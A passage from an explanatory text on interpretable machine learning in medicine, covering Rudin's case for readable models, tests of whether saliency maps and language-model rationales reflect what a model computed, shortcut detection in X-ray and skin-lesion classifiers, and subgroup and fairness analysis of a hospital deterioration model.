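Rudin argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. In her own work on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and understanding the results and correcting the data helped more than changing the algorithm. She reasons that simple models should often match complex ones because a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and such a large collection probably includes a readable one.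 The ovarian tumour models that Barreñada and colleagues built fit the claim that many different models can be about equally accurate, since they had similar AUROCs but gave different results for individual patients. The claim that one of those models will be readable is a conjecture, which Rudin acknowledges by writing "probably".

She then argues that explanations added afterwards cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model, and if it matches 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% is wrong. This is a strong objection to methods like LIME, which fit a simple stand-in model around one prediction. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried LIME on an additive model whose true input importances they could read directly, and LIME's top ten inputs included only about six of the true top ten. The objection applies less well to an exact Shapley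 value, which summarises a model without trying to reproduce it. Rudin also objects to such summaries because even a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful, as with the dog and the flute.

Rudin also argues that doctors, who know things that are not in the database, can see what a scorecard leaves out and adjust for it. A published list of inputs would let them do some of this with a black box too. She adds that complicated systems make mistakes more likely. Her example is a criminal-justice tool with more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. This matters less in a hospital where software reads the record automatically.

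She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require developers to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

The main reply is that much of medicine depends on images and text, where complex networks have a large advantage and a scorecard of pixels would be meaningless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but points to prototype networks, which she says were about as accurate as the networks they came from. These still learn a measure of similarity that nobody can read, so they are only partly transparent. She also acknowledges that explanations of black boxes can catch serious errors. One network for detecting pneumonia had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and she writes that even an added explanation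 would have revealed this error.

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support her. After Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two revealing inputs, the AUROCs of all ten models ranged from 0.8395 to 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine reached 0.8430, and plain logistic regression 0.8405. The best model, a large pretrained network called TabICL, was 0.001 ahead of the boosting machine but took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the boosting machine took 0.1 seconds. In *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, a study of Aboriginal perinatal mental health, the boosting machine had an AUROC of 0.821 and the best black-box model 0.795.

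*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUROC, 0.9188, but only because of its results on 16 synthetic datasets. On the other 24, the reported averages imply that LightGBM, a black box made of many trees, was about 0.001 ahead. Two readable models that were more compact than the boosting machine averaged 0.9105 and 0.9048, so making a model short enough to take in at a glance lowered AUROC somewhat. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) says that black boxes often outperform readable models, but it favours a readable score for hospital falls because staff can understand and check it.

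For a model like the invented hospital's, which uses vital signs and blood tests, this is enough evidence to train an additive model first and use a black box only if it performs clearly better on held-out data. None of these comparisons involved scans or free text, so they don't show that a hospital could replace its image models with additive ones.

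## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Hospitals that use neural networks to read scans depend on explanations added afterwards, so developers need to check that those explanations describe the model. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computed. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input or training sample changes in small, irrelevant ways. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a clinician. An explanation can be stable and plausible without being faithful.

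Suppose a hospital's pneumonia model, like the network that learned to use the word "portable", relies on a small mark that the portable X-ray machine prints in the corner of each image. Staff use that machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, many of whom have pneumonia. The model gives a new patient a 90% chance of pneumonia, and its heat map highlights the lower right lung, where a radiologist sees the infection. The map barely changes when the team brightens the image slightly. But the prediction falls to 20% when the team covers the mark, and only to 88% when it covers the lung instead.

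The heat map therefore misrepresents what the model relied on, even though it correctly marks the infection. This can happen because some methods mostly trace edges and contrasts, and an infected lung often contains a conspicuous white patch. A faithful map would have highlighted the corner of the image. The radiologist would have found that absurd, and the team would have discovered its mistake.

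Clinicians' preferences don't show whether an explanation reflects the model. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) mentions a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated a method called guided backpropagation highly, even though it had already failed a basic test of whether its maps depend on the model at all.

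### Removing the highest-ranked inputs

If an explanation ranks an input highly, removing that input should change the prediction a lot. In a deletion test, the team removes the top-ranked inputs and compares the new prediction with the result of removing the same number of inputs at random. Suppose the model predicts a 25% risk for a patient at the invented hospital. If removing the top three inputs lowers the prediction to 9%, while removing three random inputs lowers it to 23% on average, the result would support the ranking.

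Removing part of an input makes the input unnatural, which complicates the test. A grey square over part of an X-ray looks like nothing in the training data, so the prediction may change because of the square. In a table of patient measurements, the team might replace a high lactate with a normal one but leave the patient's very low blood pressure unchanged, a combination that appears rarely or never in the training data.

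Correlated inputs can make an important input look unimportant when it is removed. If the team removes creatinine but leaves the estimated glomerular filtration rate, the model still has a measure of kidney function, and the prediction may hardly change. A small change therefore doesn't prove that the attribution was wrong. It helps to remove related inputs together or, for images, to replace a region with the same region from another real image.

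### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) used replacement to check what heat maps had suggested about COVID-19 models. Early in the pandemic, several teams had reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays, and DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. The 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore help a network guess the diagnosis.

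The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out Spanish images and poorly elsewhere. The team had expected the Spanish data to be cleaner, because the positive and negative images came from the same region.

The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The style of these letters differed between the two sources. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million.

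As a control, they then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the letter did, and that only 4 raised the negative image's score more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds. These experiments used individual images, but they tested the model directly, so they are much stronger evidence than the heat maps alone.

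DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital can miss shortcuts that work there too. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sets of hospitals, and either could be linked to COVID-19 in both places. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much the remaining performance depended on such shortcuts.

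A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested the datasets themselves with classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can distinguish positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method can rule out only the shortcuts that its classifiers can detect.

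Some of this checking can happen before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents free software that summarises a large set of X-rays and suggests which ones to review by hand. According to the paper, adding more data doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning shortcuts.

### Randomising the model

Another way to test faithfulness is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a saliency map that still looked the same could not have been explaining what the network learned.

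They also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images, reaching more than 95% accuracy on them, but did no better than guessing on new ones. The equivalent for a medical model would be training it on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps looked the same as those from a model trained on the correct diagnoses, they would reveal nothing about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

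Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation failed, whether used alone or combined with Grad-CAM, and its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model. Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the map's values had changed.

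Later work found that the results depend on the images and the criterion for passing. Arun and colleagues randomised networks that detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A method passed if randomisation changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. On the collapsed-lung images, Grad-CAM passed, as it had in the 2018 study. The other three methods with clear results in that study had the opposite result here. Plain gradients failed, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM passed.

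*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) helps to explain such reversals. It tested networks trained to classify one particular object in pictures containing several. On these tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. A team should therefore run the test on its own model and images rather than rely on a published list of approved methods.

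Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model's weights, and the map could still be misleading. For example, a method that turned the weights into random-looking speckles would pass easily.

### Comparing heat maps with expert outlines

Many researchers compare heat maps with areas that radiologists have outlined. The usual score is intersection over union:

Overlap = area inside both the heat map and the outline / area inside either

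If the outline covers 400 squares, the heat map covers 900, and they share 300, the overlap is 300 / 1,000 = 0.30. The hit rate, a more lenient score, is how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the outline.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used both scores to evaluate seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 26.6% lower than the second group's and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher than the second group's.

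The maps could be wrong even when the model classified well. The model recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map missed the device about 64% of the time. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably contributed. It divided an image about 2,000 pixels wide into 14 by 14 squares, each roughly 140 pixels across, which could easily blur a thin tube. Maps were generally worse for small or irregularly shaped findings and better when the model was more confident.

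Arun and colleagues compared heat maps with a baseline that did not depend on the test patient's X-ray. They averaged the outlines from the training and tuning images into a single map and used it for every test patient. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map and falls when a map misses outlined pixels or highlights pixels outside the outlines.

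| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight heat-map methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average outline for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that clearly beat the average outline, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. The maps that best matched the radiologists' outlines were therefore not good evidence of what the model had learned. If a hospital mainly wants software to show where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network for that task.

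The deeper problem with expert outlines is that they show where the disease is, while a faithful map shows what the model used. The possible results look like this:

| | The heat map reflects the model | The heat map does not reflect the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model uses the diseased area** | Good overlap | Poor overlap, and the team may reject a sound model |
| **The model uses a shortcut** | Poor overlap, which is a correct warning | Usually poor overlap, but good overlap can hide the shortcut |

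Saporta and colleagues point out that three of these combinations can produce poor overlap, so a team can't tell from a low score whether the model or the map is at fault. Good overlap is ambiguous too, since the pneumonia model that relied on a scanner mark would have scored well. A sound model may also use evidence outside the outline, such as an enlarged heart, which makes fluid in the lungs more likely.

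The outlines vary in quality. Even the second group of radiologists averaged no more than 0.72 overlap with the reference outlines on any finding. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that another popular dataset, ChestX-ray14, has 984 boxes around findings, each drawn by one radiologist who had already seen the keyword for the finding. The boxes therefore can't be used to measure how often a second radiologist would have agreed.

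### Repeating the explanation

To test stability, the team can make changes that shouldn't matter, such as altering a temperature by 0.1°C, and recalculate the explanation. It can also refit the model on bootstrap samples and see how the ranking of features changes. If lactate ranks first for a patient in 184 of 200 refitted models and heart rate in the other 16, the team can reasonably tell staff that lactate mattered most. If creatinine and glomerular filtration rate swap places in half of the models, that is another reason to add their attributions together.

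Arun and colleagues trained two copies of the same network from different random starts and compared their heat maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. On the collapsed-lung X-rays, the heat-map methods had average scores between 0.18 and 0.64, while networks trained to locate the disease reached 0.98. The low scores are a reason for caution, but they don't prove that the maps were unfaithful, because two networks can learn different things from the same data and faithful maps should then differ. Likewise, a faithful explanation should change when a small change to the input moves the prediction a lot.

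Stability also can't show that a prediction is right. Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026), in *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, tested three types of model that predict hospital deaths, using records from a large critical care database. They made small random changes to the data of 1,000 patients and measured how much the predictions and feature attributions changed. They hoped to use these measurements to sort predictions into three groups: accept, accept with caution, or leave to a person.

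For logistic regression, more stable results were more often correct. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, predictions stayed stable even when they were wrong. This is likely in part because a decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses one of its cut-offs, so small changes often have no effect, whether or not the prediction is correct. For a neural network, unstable attributions did not consistently indicate a wrong prediction. A team that wants to use instability as a warning sign should first check that it predicts errors in its own model.

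### Planting a known shortcut

The tests above are hard to interpret because nobody knows what the correct explanation is. A team can avoid this problem by training a model to rely on a feature the team chose. For example, it could stamp a small triangle on 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the others, train a network on them, and confirm that adding a triangle raises the predicted probability of pneumonia. A faithful explanation should then highlight the triangle. The team should also train a network on unstamped images to check whether the method highlights triangles that the network doesn't rely on.

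*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used this design to test three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, explanations based on concepts, and rankings of the training examples that influenced a prediction. None worked well when the user didn't already know the shortcut. They were especially poor at revealing shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use.

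*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some methods may be able to reveal shortcuts nobody knew about. It compares explanations from models with and without a planted shortcut. But real teams don't have a shortcut-free copy of their model for comparison, and a developer looking at one model's explanations may not notice a difference that software can measure between two sets.

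A planted triangle is also much simpler than most medical evidence. A method that finds it may still fail to detect that a skin cancer model relies on, say, an irregular pattern of pigment.

### Auditing skin-lesion classifiers

A heat map that highlights a mole can't show whether the model used its colour, texture or border. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) instead used counterfactual images to audit five systems for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph, image-generating software made one version that the system rated as more benign and another as more malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences.

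Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference in the counterfactuals for every system, and it nearly always moved the rating towards malignant, as a dermatologist would expect. But the systems also responded to hair, skin texture and the pinkness of the surrounding skin. Darker surrounding skin moved ratings towards malignant too, most noticeably in a system whose training images showed only light skin. The counterfactuals couldn't show whether the systems were responding to skin tone or to lighting, but either would be a serious problem.

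The researchers checked the finding about pinkness by changing the colour of 20,260 real images with ordinary software. One system rated the pinker images as more benign and another rated them as more malignant, consistent with the counterfactuals. The researchers could not test most of the other differences as cleanly, because no reliable tool could, for instance, add an unusual pigment pattern without changing anything else.

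Image generators introduce their own errors. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a generated image may reflect what the generator has learned about typical images as well as how the classifier makes decisions. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their generator to change only features that affected the classifier. They also compared the benign and malignant versions with each other, so that any change the generator made to every image would cancel out.

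Rahman, Islam and colleagues tested this kind of audit against known answers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026). They built an image generator with seven adjustable settings, one for each item on a checklist that dermatologists use, and trained control classifiers to each recognise just one item. An audit passed if turning up the matching setting raised a control's output more than turning up any other setting.

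The first attempt failed because of how the researchers had built one of the controls. They wanted it to recognise a blue-white veil over the lesion, but only 41 of 33,126 images had a strong veil label. The "high" and "low" groups of training images therefore differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil. The audit's result, that the control responded to blood vessels, was probably correct. The researchers then paired images that were similar on the other six items. With these new controls, the audit identified the right item for all 16 classifiers, which covered four of the seven items. An older method that looks for concepts in a network's internal activity identified the right item for 11 of the 16.

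Even the 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels gave statistically significant responses to some settings, so significance alone did not show that a classifier had learned to use a feature. The size of the response was more informative. Turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 21 classifiers trained on the real labels of two large datasets. After adjusting for differences in scale, the increase was about four times as large as in the shuffled-label classifiers.

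The result for pigmentation still needs care because, according to a separate model used to check the images, turning up the pigmentation setting increased the blue-white veil even more than the pigmentation. A classifier that seemed to respond to pigmentation might partly have been responding to the veil. The study is still a good example for other teams because it tested the explanation method on classifiers with known answers and reported the test that failed.

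### Rationales written by language models

The same logic applies to a language model's rationales, which can leave out what influenced the answer. A team can only detect these omissions by changing something and observing the effect.

One test changes a detail of the question that should not affect the answer. For example, a team could ask a model to choose the diagnosis for 200 X-rays from a list of options, then repeat the questions with the options in a different order. If 40 answers change but none of the rationales mentions the order, those rationales left out something that affected the answer. The team can test rewordings of the question in the same way, since they can change MedGemma's answers. A hint such as "the referring doctor suspects pneumonia" is harder to interpret because a doctor's suspicion is real evidence, but the rationale should at least mention the hint if it changes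 the answer.

The team can also alter a fact that the rationale cites. If the rationale lists fever as one reason for diagnosing pneumonia, changing the temperature to normal should make the model less likely to diagnose pneumonia. If the answer stays the same, the fever may have played no part, or other findings, such as the cough and X-ray, may have been enough without it. Changing several facts separately and then together helps distinguish these cases.

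For models that read images, a more drastic test is to replace the X-ray with a blank image or another patient's. If the model still describes a shadow in the lower right lung, the description probably came from the text of the question. Researchers can also ask the model to point to the finding. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tested multimodal language models this way, using the outlines that Saporta and colleagues had collected. A wrong location is a reason to doubt the rationale, but a correct one shows only that the model can find the abnormality and, as with heat maps, not that the diagnosis depended on it.

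### The argument against explaining individual predictions

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that hospitals should not rely on current explanation methods to justify individual predictions. Drawing on the account in Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A clinician with a prediction on the screen needs to know whether it is right for this patient.
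2. An explanation shows, at best, what influenced the prediction. The clinician still has to judge whether the model used that information sensibly.
3. The clinician often has no sound basis for this judgement and falls back on intuition. If a map highlights a kidney, for example, nobody can tell whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place.
4. The explanation may itself be inaccurate, which the clinician usually can't detect.
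5. Current explanations therefore can't tell a clinician whether to trust a particular prediction, so confidence in the system should come from rigorous validation on many patients.

The argument is compatible with other uses of explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Babic and colleagues make a related argument, summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. They worry that explanations added to a black box leave users with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand it.

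The heat map experiments support the second, third and fourth premises. A map can closely match a radiologist's outline and still depend too little on the model's weights, and a doctor looking at one map cannot run a randomisation test.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mostly to images. Doctors can interpret a patient's glucose or body mass index in a way they can't interpret a single pixel. If an attribution shows that a high glucose reading raised the prediction, and the doctor knows the sample came from an arm with a glucose drip, the doctor has a good reason to ignore the prediction. Clinicians could also report such cases so that developers can look for a wider problem.

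This reply only partly answers the argument. Explanations of tabular data can reveal some errors, but a prediction can be wrong even when every highlighted value is correct and medically relevant. The doctor also needs the attribution to be faithful to the model, and the choice of baseline or the handling of correlated inputs can change which value ranks first. A sensible-looking list of inputs is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right, though an obviously wrong input is a good reason to check it.

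Cinà and colleagues also object to choosing between explanation and validation, since a hospital can have both. They note that people also misuse p-values, and researchers respond with better training rather than abandoning statistics. Some defenders of black boxes argue that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing how the drugs work. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because using complex equipment safely requires some knowledge of how it can fail. This comparison supports training staff in a system's known failures, which doesn't necessarily require an explanation of every prediction.

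Their strongest reply is that a team that finds an implausible model before a trial can fix or discard it without involving patients. Trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. The COVID-19 study gives a reason to inspect the model as well as test it, because a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Ghassemi also recommends using explanations for audits, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to show clinicians.

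Given the findings on false alarms, developers should treat an explanation as a lead to investigate. If a heat map highlights a mark in the corner of an X-ray, the team should cover or swap the mark in many images and compare the effect on predictions with the effect of random changes. If the mark drives the predictions, the team can remove it from all the images, retrain the model and validate it again on held-out data. The new model may score lower because the mark had raised the old model's score.

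## Subgroup analysis: performance in different groups of patients

A model that no longer relies on a shortcut can still work badly for some patients, and overall results on held-out data can hide this because they are averages. Subgroup analysis repeats the same checks within groups such as women, patients over 80 or patients at one hospital site. The calculations are simple, but the results are hard to interpret. Small groups give imprecise figures, and a gap between groups can come from the model, from differences between the patients or from biased records.

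### Choosing the groups and what to report

A team should choose its patient groups before it sees any results. Otherwise it could move an age boundary from 40 to 45 and make a performance gap disappear. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that the design choices in such an analysis affect the conclusions people can draw from it, and that teams should document those choices better.

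Sex, age and ethnicity are the usual starting points, because both disease and the quality of care can differ between these groups. Disease type, site and equipment can matter just as much. For example, a front-to-back chest X-ray magnifies the heart's shadow, which makes enlargement harder to judge. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that detects enlarged hearts. The network found 59% of them on back-to-front images but 46% on front-to-back ones. The figures for men and women were almost the same, at 48% and 46%.

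Records often lack the information a team needs to compare groups. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) audited models on two chest X-ray collections, one of which had no data on race or insurance. Companies also leave out group results, although regulators increasingly expect them. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-authorised AI devices, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups.

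For each group, the team should report how many patients it contains and how many had the outcome. The team should also report the AUROC, the calibration, the sensitivity and specificity at the decision threshold, and the share of patients for whom the model produced no output, all with confidence intervals.

The share of patients with no output matters because a system may abstain more often in one group than in another. Leaving those patients out can make the group's other results look too good, as in the FDA's example of a device that rejects difficult photographs.

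The AUROC is also easy to misread, because it can be lower within a group than across all patients even when nothing is wrong with the model. For example, a model that ranks patients by age alone might have an AUROC of 0.70 across a whole hospital, but its AUROC among patients of the same age is 0.5 because it ranks them all equally.

### The problem of small groups

Before recalibration, the invented model alerts for 285 of the 500 patients who deteriorate, a sensitivity of 57%. Its results by age look like this:

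| Age | Patients | Deteriorated | Alerted among those | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 800 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 31–60% |
| 40–64 | 3,700 | 140 | 78 | 56% | 47–64% |
| 65 and over | 5,500 | 320 | 189 | 59% | 54–64% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 285 | 57% | 53–61% |

The model seems to miss more of the younger patients, but their interval includes 57%. The table uses Wilson's formula for the intervals, as Bissoto and colleagues did:

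Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of patients in the group who deteriorated, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula fails in very small groups. If a model catches none of the 5 patients who deteriorated, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, whereas Wilson's gives 0% to 43%.

Comparing the younger patients with everyone else leads to the same conclusion. The model caught 267 of the other 460 patients who deteriorated, or 58%, which is 13 points more than among the younger patients (95% interval about −3 to 29). The model may be slightly better for patients under 40, or it may miss a much larger share of them. Reporting "no significant difference by age" would be accurate but misleading, because many readers would take it as evidence that the model works equally well at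 every age.

The hospital would need about 150 deteriorations among patients under 40 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points. That would take roughly 3,000 patients of that age instead of 800. The team could add records from earlier years or other hospitals. If it can't, it should state that the model's sensitivity for patients under 40 is uncertain and keep counting deteriorations in this group during the silent trial.

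Even very large datasets run short of patients once a team divides them into subgroups. Adu Bonsu compared two models for predicting deaths in intensive care, using a test set of more than 50,000 patients. Of the groups defined by one characteristic, 75% were large enough to test properly for a difference in discrimination between the models, compared with 31% of groups defined by two characteristics and none of those defined by three. Significance tests also became unreliable in small groups. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true difference between the models, the test was significant 61% of the time, about twice the rate standard theory predicted.

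Subgroup performance is even harder to measure for rare diseases. One of the collections in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* had 1,500 test studies but only 3 to 19 positive cases of each rare finding. With three cases, a single miss changes the sensitivity by 33 percentage points, even before dividing the patients by sex or age.

### Many comparisons and overlapping groups

A team that makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if no real gaps exist (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each gap must be significant at the 0.25% level. This prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps harder to find, so it is a poor choice when the aim is to protect patients. A reasonable compromise is to name a few important groups in advance, report their gaps with uncorrected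 confidence intervals, and treat any other gaps as hypotheses to test on new patients.

Rankings of groups from worst to best are especially unreliable. Adu Bonsu ranked 158 groups by a score that combined the death rate with the disagreement between the two models, then ranked them by disagreement alone in a separate set of patients. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.03. The rankings used different measures, but a stable pattern should still have produced a higher correlation.

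Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, steadies a small group's estimate by moving it towards the overall figure. The weight on the group's own data is:

Weight = variance of true values between groups / (that variance + the estimate's sampling variance)

Suppose true sensitivities differ between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimate for patients under 40 has a standard error of about 8 points, so its weight is 25 / (25 + 62), or 0.29. The pooled estimate is 0.29 × 45% + 0.71 × 57%, or about 54%. This is the better guess if younger patients are much like everyone else. If the model does fail for them, the pooled estimate understates the failure, so the team should also report the raw 45%.

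Merging small groups into one called "other" is a cruder way to increase the sample size. The model might work well for one ethnic group in that category and badly for another, and the merged figure would not reflect its performance in either.

Checking each characteristic separately can also miss a problem in patients with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 45% for young women and older men but 69% for young men and older women. If the four groups have equal numbers of deteriorations, sensitivity is 57% for women, men, younger patients and older patients alike. But checking every combination quickly becomes impossible. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three sites make 120 combinations, with an average of about four of the invented hospital's 500 deteriorations in each.

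### Calibration and equal error rates

Even with unlimited data, a team could not give every group equal results on every measure. Suppose 5% of surgical patients and 10% of medical patients deteriorate. In both groups the system catches 60% of the deteriorations, and 20% of its alerts are right. For 1,000 patients of each kind, the counts are:

| | Surgical | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorate | 50 | 100 |
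| Correct alerts | 30 | 60 |
| False alerts | 120 | 240 |
| Stay well | 950 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 12.6% | 26.7% |

A medical patient who stays well is therefore twice as likely to trigger a false alert. This follows from an equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about software that predicts reoffending:

False-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

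Here p is the prevalence of the outcome, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of alerts that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false-positive rates must differ. If the hospital cut false alerts for medical patients to 114 to match the surgical false-positive rate, and still caught 60% of deteriorations, more than a third of medical alerts would be correct, compared with a fifth of surgical alerts.

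*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the predicted risks themselves. In a calibrated model, the predicted risks in each group add up to the number of events. Suppose patients who deteriorate have an average predicted risk of 30% in both groups. The 50 surgical patients who deteriorate then account for 15 of the 50 expected events, and the other 35 are spread over the 950 who stay well, whose average risk is 3.7%. The 100 medical patients who deteriorate account for 30 of the 100 expected events, and the other 70 are spread over the 900 who stay well, whose average risk is 7.8%. The groups can have the same average risk both among patients who deteriorate and among those who stay well only if prevalence is equal or the model predicts perfectly.

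People therefore have to decide whether unequal calibration or unequal false-positive rates would do less harm. If a false alert leads only to a short visit from a nurse, it seems sensible to keep the predicted risks calibrated, so that a predicted risk of 20% means the same in every group, and to accept different false-positive rates. If a false alert leads to an operation, patients who would have stayed well have a stronger claim to equal protection from false alerts.

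*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that a system can output calibrated risks and still make recommendations with equal error rates, because calibration applies to the risks and error rates apply to the recommendations. The simplest way to do this on a ward would be to use a different risk threshold for each group. Patients with the same predicted risk could then receive different care, so the hospital would still have to choose between equal error rates and treating patients with the same risk alike.

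*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows which performance gaps between groups to expect from the best possible model. These gaps depend on why the groups differ and on whether the model uses group membership as an input.

| How the groups differ | Best model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
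|---|---|---|
| Different mix of patients, but the same risk for the same findings | Calibrated in each group; error rates generally differ | The same |
| Different prevalence, but the disease looks the same | Equal error rates; generally miscalibrated by group | Calibrated in each group; error rates generally differ |
| The disease looks different, or the same findings carry a different risk | Generally neither | Calibrated in each group; error rates generally differ |

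A gap in sensitivity between groups doesn't prove that a model is flawed. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting patients so that the groups have a similar mix of ages, for example, and checking whether the gap remains. Their framework assumes that more accurate predictions serve every group's interests. This is reasonable when higher-risk patients benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone, but less so when one emergency team covers the whole hospital.

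### When the recorded outcome is biased

A model can be well calibrated in every group and still disadvantage one of them, because calibration compares predictions with the recorded outcome, which may be biased. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports a large-scale example. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's health costs and did not use race as an input.

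The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Calibration on costs was similar for the two groups. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and less well-controlled diabetes than White patients with the same scores.

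Costs were a poor measure of need because the system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients for the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include barriers to reaching care and, for patients who reached it, worse treatment or less trust. An accurate prediction of costs therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

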